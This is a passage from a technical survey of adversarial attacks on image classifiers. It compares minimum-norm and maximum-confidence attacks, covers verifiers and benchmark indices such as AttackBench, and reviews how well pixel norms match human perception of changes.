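With 1,000 steps, σ-zero changed a median of 11 of the 3,072 values in an image to fool one robust CIFAR-10 network, compared with 26 for FMN. Against the most robust CIFAR-10 network tested, the medians were 32 for σ-zero and 52 for FMN. The strongest competing attack, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary, came closer to σ-zero's results but took far longer. On a standard ImageNet network, it changed a median of 7 values and took 232 seconds per image, while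 σ-zero changed 5 values and took about 1 second.

### Correcting DeepFool's geometry

The smallest L2 perturbation ends on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested whether DeepFool's perturbations satisfy these conditions. On a CIFAR-10 network, many of them still caused misclassification after being shortened by almost 10%, so they had gone past the boundary. The cosine similarity between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary, which is 1 for a minimal perturbation, was 0.89 for a small network but only 0.14 and 0.21 for two larger ones.

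SuperDeepFool adds a correction after DeepFool has changed the label. It computes the gradient at the point DeepFool has reached and keeps only the part of the total perturbation parallel to that gradient. If the corrected image no longer fools the model, the attack runs DeepFool again from that image. The cosine rose to between 0.72 and 0.92 on the three networks.

In the curved example, the correction moves the point from (1.92, 0.38) to (0.64, 1.12) and reduces the perturbation's length from 1.96 to 1.29. The new point is well past the boundary, and searching back along the same line would reduce the length to 0.95, about 3% above the minimum. A perturbation that is only locally minimal also meets the boundary at a right angle, so passing both checks does not prove that a perturbation is the smallest.

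Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the attacks on two standard networks. The table gives the median L2 distance and the average number of gradients computed per image. ALMA, a 2021 attack, adjusts its penalty weight during a single run. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack is part of AutoAttack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 distance | Gradients | ImageNet distance | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
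| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 |

(ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so DeepFool's 23 gradients cannot include a separate one for every class.)

DeepFool's perturbations are about three times as large as the smallest ones found, which matters for older studies that used it to measure robustness. Carlini and Wagner's attack used thousands of times as many gradients as SuperDeepFool and still found larger perturbations. On a robust MNIST network, ALMA found slightly smaller perturbations than SuperDeepFool, with a median size of 1.26 against 1.37, but used about 20 times as many gradients.

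### Comparing an attack with the true minimum

Comparing attacks shows which one finds smaller perturbations, but not how close those perturbations are to the minimum. Each attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum, so measuring the gap requires a verifier, which can prove that no smaller perturbation works.

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues searched for the exact minimum perturbations that would fool an MNIST network with three layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights, which labelled 97% of images correctly. They tried to turn each of ten images into each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 cases. They ran these cases for L∞ and L1, and repeated them on an adversarially trained copy of the network. Each search started from the result of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

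| Network and norm | Cases the verifier finished | Average improvement on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 12% |
| Standard, L1 | 6 of 90 | too few cases |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 12% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6% |

The average gaps are fairly small, but many individual gaps are 30% or 40%, as mentioned earlier. The averages also leave out the cases the verifier could not finish. On the standard network under L∞, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the finished cases and 0.063 over all 90, so the finished cases were mostly those with a close adversarial example. The gap in the unfinished cases could be larger or smaller.

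Large gaps tended to occur together. On the adversarially trained network, the attack did poorly on an image of a 9 for many targets, and the true minima were 21% to 47% smaller than the perturbations it found. Taking random steps before the search did not help much, but after a small step towards the true minimum, gradient descent found it. The difficulty was therefore choosing where to start, and repeated random restarts would not necessarily have revealed the problem.

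The attack estimated the ratio between the two networks' average distances more accurately than the distances themselves. In the 35 L∞ cases that the verifier finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the exact average distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's figures, 0.042 and 0.18, give nearly the same factor, 4.3, because they were too large by about the same proportion on both networks.

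### How far verification reaches in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, partly through an annual competition that runs them on standard hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), on the competition held in Lisbon, again compares the tools by speed and by how well they scale.

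Exact answers are still limited to small problems. *FocusBranch* (2026) checks whether changing a given number of pixels can alter a label. It settled 2,799 of 3,189 cases, most of them within a limit of half an hour each. It settled 99.8% of cases for three pixels, 86.6% for five, and a smaller share for six. The largest network was tested only at three pixels. Because L0 distances are whole numbers, a proof that changing five pixels cannot alter the label, together with an attack that succeeds with six, shows that the minimum is six. But σ-zero's median distances on two robust MNIST networks were 9 and 16 pixels, beyond the range of these tests.

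For larger networks, a verifier can often prove a safe radius that is smaller than the minimal distance. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses binary search to find the largest radius that its verifier can prove safe for a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The verifier may fail to prove a radius safe even when no adversarial example exists within it, so the result is only a lower bound on the minimal distance. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and the minimum must lie between the two.

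The width of that range depends on the problem. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) narrows the gap between proved bounds and PGD's results under L2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. But it replaces the exact problem with an easier one, called a convex relaxation, and notes that the bounds from all such methods must become loose for large enough perturbations.

Attacks can also cause much of the gap. *E-Globe* (2026) measures how close PGD comes to the worst possible output within a budget, on 100 CIFAR-10 images. PGD took 0.002 seconds on average, but its gap to the optimum was often above 0.2, while the gap for E-Globe's method stayed below 0.005. This shows that a fast gradient attack can stop well short of the optimum. However, these gaps are in the network's output, not the perturbation's size, and PGD can find a wrong label without finding the worst output.

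### AttackBench's optimality index

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared each attack with the best result that any of them found, because exact minima are infeasible to compute for most networks. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and fixed-budget attacks were combined with a search for the smallest ε that worked.

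For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance found by any attack. These distances give a reference robustness–perturbation curve, which reaches zero at some budget ε₀. If the network's accuracy without an attack is ρ, the area under the reference curve is A*, and the area under one attack's curve up to ε₀ is A, that attack's optimality is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. The global score is the average over networks.

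The five test images from the earlier example had distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2. The accuracy without an attack is 80%, ε₀ is 0.2, and the area A* is the average distance, 0.056. Suppose an attack finds 0.03 instead of 0.02 and 0.07 instead of 0.05, but finds the correct distances for the other three images. Its area is 0.062, so its optimality is (0.16 − 0.062) / (0.16 − 0.056), or 94%. Two of its distances are 50% and 40% too large, but the score remains high because the image with the largest distance contributes most of the area.

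σ-zero came first under L0, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. Under L∞, the targeted version of Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and 99.2%, although Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack. DDN ranked first under L2 on both datasets, which is hard to square with its weak ImageNet result in the SuperDeepFool comparison. The networks, settings and ways of scoring differed, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere. No attack reached 100%, which means that each one missed a smaller perturbation that another found. Because attacks can complement one another in this way, Scionis and colleagues combine several of them into ensembles.

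DeepFool did badly. Its Foolbox version scored 40.6% on CIFAR-10 under L2 and 46.8% under L∞, while FGSM with a search over ε scored 62.9% under L∞. DeepFool had easily beaten FGSM in 2015, but FGSM had to use one ε for every image in that comparison.

Software differences sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet under L∞, one library's Auto-PGD scored 97%, while the original code scored 39.1%. The library used the DLR loss by default, and the original used cross-entropy. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, another library's version scored about 26% instead of 90.9% because it restarted five times and used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

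Scionis and colleagues note that the index measures optimality only relative to the attacks in the pool. If all the attacks miss the same small perturbation, the best of them can still score 100%. The exact minima from 2017 suggest that this could happen, since gradient attacks that start from the same image can all go in the wrong direction.

### Do L1 attacks need concentrated changes?

L1 attacks on images tend to change a few values heavily, like the smallest L1 perturbation in the linear example, which changed only one number. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) tested whether L1 attacks have to concentrate their changes in this way.

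They kept the total L1 budget fixed, at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and added a cap on how much any single value could change. They then ran three attacks, including Auto-PGD and FMN, on six standard networks. In all 18 combinations, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate, and the median was 97%. The largest change in a typical perturbation fell by 80%. (For the third attack, SLIDE, adding the cap also changed the projection method, so its results do not isolate the effect of the cap.)

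Auto-PGD fooled a standard ImageNet network on 89% of images without a cap on the change to each value, and on 85% with a cap of 4/255. Under that cap, using the whole L1 budget requires changing at least 1,275 values, which is less than 1% of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 image. The capped perturbation is therefore more spread out but can still be sparse. The result suggests that many values are almost as useful for the attack as the best few, and that a perturbation can be close to the L1 minimum without resembling it.

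The attack has to account for the cap while it searches. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished FMN perturbations to 16/255, the success rate on a CIFAR-10 network was 3.8%, compared with 91.9% when FMN searched under the cap. Clipping removes part of the finished perturbation, and the attack can't then compensate elsewhere.

On two networks adversarially trained to resist L∞ attacks, every cap tested reduced Auto-PGD's success rate by more than 5% of its original value. On one of these networks, a cap of 4/255 did not reduce SLIDE's success rate.

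The experiment also showed, without using a verifier, that a search can miss successful perturbations. On an ImageNet transformer, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed successful perturbations on at least 15% of the images. More computation narrowed a similar gap on another ImageNet network, where Auto-PGD's success rate was 4 percentage points higher with a cap of 64/255 than without one after one run, and 2 points higher after five.

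## Should a security test look for the smallest change or the most damaging one?

Biggio and Roli think minimal perturbations are useful for studying how sensitive a model is, but not for deciding whether it is secure, even if an attack finds the exact minimal distance for every image. Someone who wants to get malware past a detector can make only certain changes without breaking the program. Biggio and Roli think it more reasonable to assume that this attacker will use those changes to make the detector as confident as possible of the wrong answer, and not stop at the first change that works.

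They support this with cases where confident adversarial examples broke defences proposed against minimal ones. They also argue that minimal perturbations can only give a guarantee about an average level of perturbation, while a security test needs a worst-case guarantee.

### The maximum-confidence attack

Biggio and Roli write fₗ(x′) for the score that the model gives class l on the altered input x′, and k for the correct class. The attacker chooses x′ to maximise

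Ω(x′) = max over l ≠ k of fₗ(x′) − fₖ(x′),

subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and to a lower and an upper limit on every entry of x′. The distance d is usually a norm, and d_max is the budget. Ω is the negative of the margin, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. If the attacker wants one particular wrong class, the objective becomes that class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

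The limits on entries keep pixels valid, but an attacker can also use them to freeze a pixel by setting both of its limits to its original value. Freezing the background pixels confines the perturbation to one object, as an attack on a physical object requires.

The pig picture from earlier scored 6 for pig, 4 for dog and 1 for airliner. Suppose one allowed perturbation changes these scores to 3, 3.1 and 1, and another changes them to 3, 2 and 5. Both cause a misclassification, but Ω is 0.1 for the first and 2 for the second, so the maximum-confidence attacker chooses the second even if that perturbation is larger.

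If both searches were perfect, minimum-norm and maximum-confidence attacks would fool the model on the same images at any given perturbation budget. They would differ only in how far past the decision boundary they move each input.

That extra distance matters when the attacker computes the perturbation on a model slightly different from the real one. Suppose the attacker uses the earlier linear classifier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 at (1, 1), but the real one is g(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2, which also scores that input 5. The minimal perturbation for f, (−0.6, −0.8), lowers g's score only to 0.2, so the attack fails. The perturbation for an L2 budget of 1.2, (−0.72, −0.96), lowers it to −0.76, so the attack succeeds.

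### Did confident examples break defences that minimal ones could not?

Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ, for producing confident examples. Its penalty is

max(highest other score − target's score, −κ).

With κ = 0, this is the margin loss described earlier, and with κ = 20, it keeps falling until the target leads by 20. The attack still minimises the perturbation's size while requiring the target to lead by κ. In the linear example, requiring a score of −1 gives (−0.72, −0.96), the same perturbation that the attacker with a budget of 1.2 chose. Minimising size is therefore compatible with high confidence, and the input ends up on the boundary only when the attack requires nothing more than a misclassification.

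Biggio and Roli cite this work as evidence that defences proposed against minimal adversarial examples fail against confident ones. The defence was defensive distillation, in which the defender trains a network with its scores divided by a constant T before softmax, then uses its output probabilities as labels for a second network trained the same way. After training, the second network no longer divides its scores by T. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

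Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in two ways, only one of which used confident examples. Their direct attack was a minimum-norm attack, with κ = 0, and it succeeded on every image under L0, L2 and L∞. For randomly chosen target classes, distillation raised the average L2 distance between the original images and the adversarial examples from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the distillation temperature T had almost no correlation with this distance.

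The earlier attacks had instead failed because training with T = 100 makes the scores roughly 100 times larger. The sum of their magnitudes averaged 482 in the distilled network, against 5.8 in the ordinary one. Scores this large make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, as in the pig example with scores of 600, 400 and 100. When Carlini and Wagner gave the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy's group a loss based on scores, it no longer failed, so the problem was the loss and not the search for a small change.

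Carlini and Wagner's second attack does support Biggio and Roli. It takes adversarial examples made on an ordinary MNIST network and tries them on another network. To see how confidence affects transfer, Carlini and Wagner first used two ordinary networks, each trained on half of the data. The success rate rose linearly as the confidence parameter κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network was distilled, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. A defender who tested transfer with barely misclassified examples would therefore have overestimated the protection from distillation. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence test it with both a strong direct attack and a transfer attack that uses high-confidence examples.

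A robot-vision experiment that Biggio and Roli describe supports their case better. The robot recognises 28 objects, such as cups and detergent bottles, by computing features with a deep network and passing them to a simpler classifier. One version of the system rejected any image whose features were far from those of the training images, but this worked only against small perturbations. Larger ones made an image's features indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker was aiming for, even though the image still looked nothing like that class. A tester who tried only small changes would have overestimated the defence.

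A minimum-norm attack could have found the same weakness if only wrong answers that the system accepted had counted as successes. The minimal distances would then have been larger, but still too small to make the system safe. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as success in a test.

### Transfer and repeated steps

In 2016, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* found that multi-step examples transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones on ImageNet networks, and concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against a model whose internals the attacker cannot see. If confident examples transfer better, we would expect the opposite result, because iterative attacks raise the loss much further on the model they attack. More generally, the kinds of examples that adversarial training had most trouble resisting were also less likely to transfer.

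Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain this in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) through what they call interactions between parts of a perturbation. They divide the perturbation into patches and measure how much the loss rises when the attacker applies only some of them. The interaction between two patches is the rise they cause together minus the sum of the rises they cause separately, averaged over which other patches are present. If two patches each raise the loss by 1 alone and by 5 together, their interaction is 3.

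For a linear score, all interactions between pixels are zero. FGSM treats the loss as linear, so it changes each pixel according to that pixel's individual effect. An iterative attack computes its second gradient after it has changed the image, so it tends to select changes that work well in combination with the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that multi-step attacks generally produce larger interactions than single-step attacks, and that multi-step perturbations transfer less well.

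The combinations are a weakness because they depend on details of the attacked network. Another network may respond to each of the two patches but not to the combination, so its loss rises by 2 instead of 5. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to differences in which class networks rank second. For the pig picture, one network may rank "dog" second while another ranks "airliner" second, and a perturbation that exploits the first network's confusion with dogs may have little effect on the other.

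Later attacks kept the repeated steps but made them less specific to one network. The momentum iterative attack carries part of its earlier gradients into each new step, so the latest gradient has less influence. Another method averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Zhang and colleagues prove that these and ten other ways of improving transfer all reduce interactions. When they added a penalty on interactions to an attack, transfer improved significantly. This is better evidence for their explanation than the correlation alone, because they changed the interactions deliberately. The 2016 advice to use a single step therefore applies to plain iterative attacks, not to every attack that repeats its steps.

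The two findings about transfer are compatible. Carlini and Wagner kept the same attack and found that its examples transferred better when pushed further past the decision boundary. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* compared different attacks, and the one that did more damage to the original network transferred less well because its examples were fitted more closely to that network. High confidence on one model helps transfer only to the extent that other models share the weakness the attack exploits.

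### What counts as confidence?

The softmax probability is a poor measure of how far an attack has gone. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) altered a photograph of an arctic fox until a ResNet-50 network labelled it "radio" with 100% confidence, and then kept altering it. The highest score before softmax rose from about 100 to about 500 and then to about 4,000, while the confidence stayed at 100%. No genuine image in the ImageNet validation set scored above about 52 on this network.

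They also measured transfer during the attack, using examples made on one network and tested on another. The softmax confidence jumped to 100% almost immediately, while the scores and the share of examples that transferred kept rising. The transfer rate reached 100% at the end only because they dropped examples that had not transferred after 500 steps. They set no limit on the perturbation's size, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of higher confidence from the effect of a larger change.

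A network can have low confidence in its answer on a strong adversarial example. Ozbulak and colleagues changed a picture of an apple to raise the scores of two classes at once. The top two scores reached about 523 and 522, and the third was about 14. Softmax split the probability between the top two classes, so the network's confidence was only 57%. In tests of this kind of attack, confidence stayed around 60% while transfer to other networks kept improving.

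Biggio and Roli's objective for an arbitrary wrong label handles this case correctly because it subtracts the score of the correct class, so the attack gets full credit when both leading classes are wrong. Their objective for a chosen wrong class does not, because it subtracts the highest other score and is therefore close to 1. Values of either objective, Ω, can't be compared across networks, since multiplying every score by 100 multiplies Ω by 100 without changing any label. Distillation has roughly this effect.

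### When confidence gives an attack away

Pushing the scores as high as possible can make an adversarial example easier to detect. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) proposed rejecting any image whose top score is abnormally high for its class. Their threshold for each class was the upper quartile of the scores of correctly classified training images, plus k times the interquartile range (the distance between the lower and upper quartiles). If the middle half of a class's scores lay between 10 and 14, k = 3 would put the threshold at 14 + 3 × 4 = 26. On ResNet-50, the test wrongly flagged 0.009% of genuine ImageNet images with k = 3 and none with k = 4.

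An attacker who knows about the threshold can keep the score below it. Ozbulak and colleagues consider it unfair to the defender to assume that the attacker knows both the model and the defence. They may be right about many real attackers, but this does not help a defender who wants to know the worst case. The threshold takes little computation and catches careless attacks, so the most confident example an attacker can make is not always the most dangerous.

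*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences. Two were detectors against which neither the smallest change nor the most damaging one works. One of these compares an image's scores before and after random noise is added. Examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack lie so close to the decision boundary that noise changes their scores more than it changes those of genuine images. PGD examples lie so far past the boundary that noise changes their scores less. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a genuine image of another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, this reduced the defence's accuracy to 17%. Averaging over the random noise during the attack reduced it to 0%.

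The other detector accepts an image as genuine if its label stays the same under random noise but an attack can find a decision boundary close to it. Minimal adversarial examples tend to fail the noise check, and very confident ones fail the distance check. Tramèr and colleagues made a confident example, then searched the line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks. Accuracy fell below 1%, and the detector caught none of the examples.

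The damage an attack does thus depends on the whole system, including any detector. Biggio and Roli's advice to maximise confidence is sound for a plain classifier, but the resulting attack fails against these detectors, so a tester who relied on it would overestimate the defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that testers have to design attacks by hand for each defence, because for any fixed attack someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust.

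### What an average hides

Biggio and Roli also argue that a tester should use a security evaluation curve (another name for the robustness–perturbation curve) because it shows how much accuracy drops at each budget. They say that minimal perturbations can only provide guarantees against an average level of perturbation. Two models, each tested on four images, show where this objection applies.

| | Model A | Model B |
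|---|---|---|
| Minimal distances | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.4 | 25% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.6 | 25% | 0% |

The mean makes the models look equally robust, although B is far better against an attacker with a budget of 0.4 and worse against one with a budget of 0.6. A's mean depends mostly on a single image that is very hard to attack. The objection applied to practice at the time, since Carlini and Wagner reported average distances, as did the DeepFool experiments. The median is more informative, because it is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to half, but it is only one point on the curve.

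The objection applies only to averaging the distances. The full list of distances still determines the whole curve, and therefore the worst case at each budget.

Biggio and Roli write that a curve ensures that accuracy will not drop by more than a given amount as long as the perturbation stays within ε. If an attack produced the curve, this is true only if the attack finds a misclassification whenever one exists. A maximum-confidence attack can miss some, just as a minimum-norm attack can overestimate distances, so neither attack provides a guarantee.

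### Curves from minimum-norm attacks

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, used minimum-norm attacks to draw such curves. They tested 30 models designed to be robust, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. For each image, they ran several attacks and kept the smallest distance any of them found.

They built each ensemble greedily, starting from an empty one and repeatedly giving more queries (forward or backward passes through the model) to whichever attack most improved AttackBench's optimality index per extra query. They stopped at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They used 17 of the models to choose the ensembles and the other 13 to test them.

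One of the attacks in the pool was a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. It keeps Auto-PGD's rule for halving the step size but adjusts the budget as FMN does. With a modest modification, then, the same gradient search can look for either the smallest change or the most damaging one.

Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack, the usual standard. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. The table gives the results for the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 test models. The reference budget is the one researchers normally use for AutoAttack.

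| Norm | Ensemble at least as good over the whole curve | Ensemble at least as good at the reference budget | Average robust accuracy at the reference budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower with the ensemble |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower with the ensemble |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points lower with AutoAttack |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The largest gain was under L2 on an ImageNet model, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the ensemble left 15.5%.

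AutoAttack did better than the ensemble mainly under L∞ at the reference budget. It found a lower robust accuracy on eight of the 13 models, tied on four, and did worse on one. The differences were at most 0.9 percentage points. Scionis and colleagues point out that they chose the ensembles to do well over the whole curve, not at that budget. AutoAttack remains the better choice for someone who needs a single L∞ figure at the reference budget.

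Looking for the most damaging change within a fixed budget can also take less computation. At the reference budgets, AutoAttack used between 192 and about 7,000 queries per image on the test models, depending on the model and norm. It needed very few when the model was easy to fool. But each run covers only one budget, while a search for the smallest change gives the whole curve across budgets with 12,000 queries.

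### Rankings that depend on the budget

Public leaderboards rank defences by robust accuracy at one budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞. They computed these rankings with AutoAttack, so the changes come from crossing curves of robust accuracy against budget rather than from a switch to minimum-norm attacks. A tester can find such changes with either kind of attack by testing more than one budget.

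Two of the CIFAR-10 models change order as the L2 budget grows. One was trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, and the other only against L∞. At the reference budget of 0.5, the L∞-only model has the higher robust accuracy, 70.3% against 58.9%, but at larger budgets the other model does better. Under L∞ attacks, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models change order solely beyond the reference budget, which suggests that much of the reordering there happens at smaller budgets.

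The proposed Defense Optimality Index avoids the need to choose a budget. Taking the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved on each image gives the curve of an imaginary best defence. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this best curve. The two CIFAR-10 models score almost the same, with 60.4% for the first and 59.5% for the second.

Biggio and Roli's objection to averages applies to this index too, because the area under a robustness–perturbation curve is the mean minimal distance, as in the AttackBench example. Models A and B in the earlier example both have an area of 0.5. If they are the only models in the pool and their columns list the same four images in the same order, the best distances are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.4. Their mean is 0.725, so both models score 0.5/0.725, or 69%. The index cannot show that only one of them is safe at 0.4.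 Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area is an average, and advise choosing between defences by looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

Every model in a ranking shares the same denominator, so the index ranks models in the same order as their mean distances. Adding a stronger model to the pool lowers the other scores but leaves their order unchanged. A score of 80% therefore measures how a model compares with current defences, not how much protection it gives.

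The pool of attacks also limits the method, because it contains only gradient-based attacks with full access to the model. Scionis and colleagues say that it does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients or contain parts without usable gradients. Such a model could get large minimal distances and rank highly because every attack in the pool failed for the same reason. AutoAttack is partly protected against this because one of its four attacks uses no gradients. Scionis and colleagues note that testers can add gradient-free attacks to the pool, since the method needs only the distance that each attack finds for each image.

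## Does a small measured distance mean a change that people cannot see?

Researchers often ask for small perturbations because they want people not to notice them. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks with pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no reason.

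A norm is a poor measure of what people see if it is large for a change they barely notice or small for a change they see clearly. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that the usual norms have both faults.

Studies also test different things. In some, people compare an altered image with the original. In others, they judge whether a single image looks altered, and in others they only say what the image shows. People can easily recognise a cat in a noisy photograph, so a change can be obvious and still not stop them from identifying the image correctly.

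### Large distances that people barely notice

Take a grey-scale image of 32 by 32 pixels with vertical black and white stripes, each four pixels wide. Shift it one pixel to the right, and let the column that falls off one side reappear on the other. One column in four now changes from black to white or back, which is 256 pixels in all. The shift has an L0 and L1 size of 256, an L2 size of 16 and an L∞ size of 1, the largest possible. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 size of only about 1 on this image. (A photograph of a clear sky would change much less, because the size of a shift depends on how many sharp edges the image has.)

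Sharif and colleagues measured two examples from earlier work, in which a slight shift and rotation made a network label a dog "cat" and a horse "truck". In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.8, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87. A search for the smallest norm would never return such a perturbation. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same criticism of norms, and adds that removing a few important edges can change what people see even when the measured distance is small.

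Colour and texture can also change a lot without looking suspicious. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that alter them with no limit on the norm. In a test, 598 online workers saw each pair of images for three seconds and picked the one that looked more realistic. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for colour changes and 43.3% for texture changes, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

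### Small distances that people notice

Sen and colleagues tested whether any pixel norm could predict when people notice a change. They recruited 68 online workers and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Each worker started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until it became just noticeable. The study used ten kinds of perturbation, including the directions found by FGSM and PGD.

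If a perturbation changes *s* values by *a* brightness levels each, its size is *a* × *s*^(1/*p*) in any norm with *p* above zero. If such a norm predicted when people notice a change, two perturbations that change the same number of values should become noticeable at the same *a*, whatever the value of *p*. On the cat photograph, 288 red values scattered at random became noticeable at a median of 62 levels, but 288 red values around the eyes became noticeable at 37, a difference that no choice of *p* can explain.

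In the panda photograph, people noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 levels, but noticed a change to the whole image only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal. Among the norms, p = 3 fit best, but attacks rarely use it, and it still left a lot of variation. The study covered only three photographs, and the workers could look back at the original at any time, which people who see an altered image in practice usually cannot do.

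Within one kind of attack, larger perturbations are generally easier to spot. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) showed workers photographs of faces one at a time and asked whether each had been altered. For one attack, the majority answer was right for 47% of images at the smallest perturbation budget tested and 82% at the largest, which was five times as large. At twice the smallest budget, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, and the majority answer was right for 60% of images.

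Redgrave and Czajka (2025) ran a similar survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, with L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed larger ones at a "semi-consistent rate". The standard budget of 8/255 therefore does not guarantee that people cannot see the change.

An attacker can also hide a change by choosing its place and pattern. *IAP* (2025) does this for adversarial patches, which confine the perturbation to one region of the image. In its test, 28 participants with a background in machine learning saw each altered image beside its original. They identified an ordinary patch 94.5% of the time and the *IAP* patch 4.2%.

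Few attacks are published with a test of this kind, and the tests differ too much for their rates to be compared directly. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a common procedure in which each participant rates how modified 106 images look, on a five-point scale. The images include both genuine and altered ones, but a participant may not see two versions of the same image. The procedure excludes anyone who fails two or more of six attention checks.

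### Small distances that change the right answer

A perturbation with a small measured distance can turn an image into a picture of something else. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of different digits in MNIST. One pair, a 7 and a 9, had an L2 distance of only 3.21. Raising the 7's black pixels by 0.3 and lowering its white ones by 0.3 would only fade it, but would move it about 8.4. The 7 is therefore closer in L2 to the 9 than to a faded copy of itself. The L∞ distances are in the right order, at 0.996 to the 9 and 0.3 to the faded 7, and Goodfellow used comparisons like this to argue for L∞.

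Sharif and colleagues tested all three common norms on 399 people, 201 for L0 and 99 for each of the other two. Each participant labelled 25 images from one of three groups: unaltered images, ordinary adversarial examples, or images altered to mislead both people and the network. The table gives the average share of images that people labelled correctly.

| Norm and dataset | Distance | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Altered to mislead people too |
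|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For L0, a member of the team redrew digits by hand in a photo editor. People were confident about the results, and their 3% accuracy is below the 10% they would have got by guessing, so they were clearly seeing a different digit. For the other norms, the researchers steered the attack towards images with low structural similarity to the original. (Structural similarity, or SSIM, is a score that compares brightness, contrast and local patterns.)

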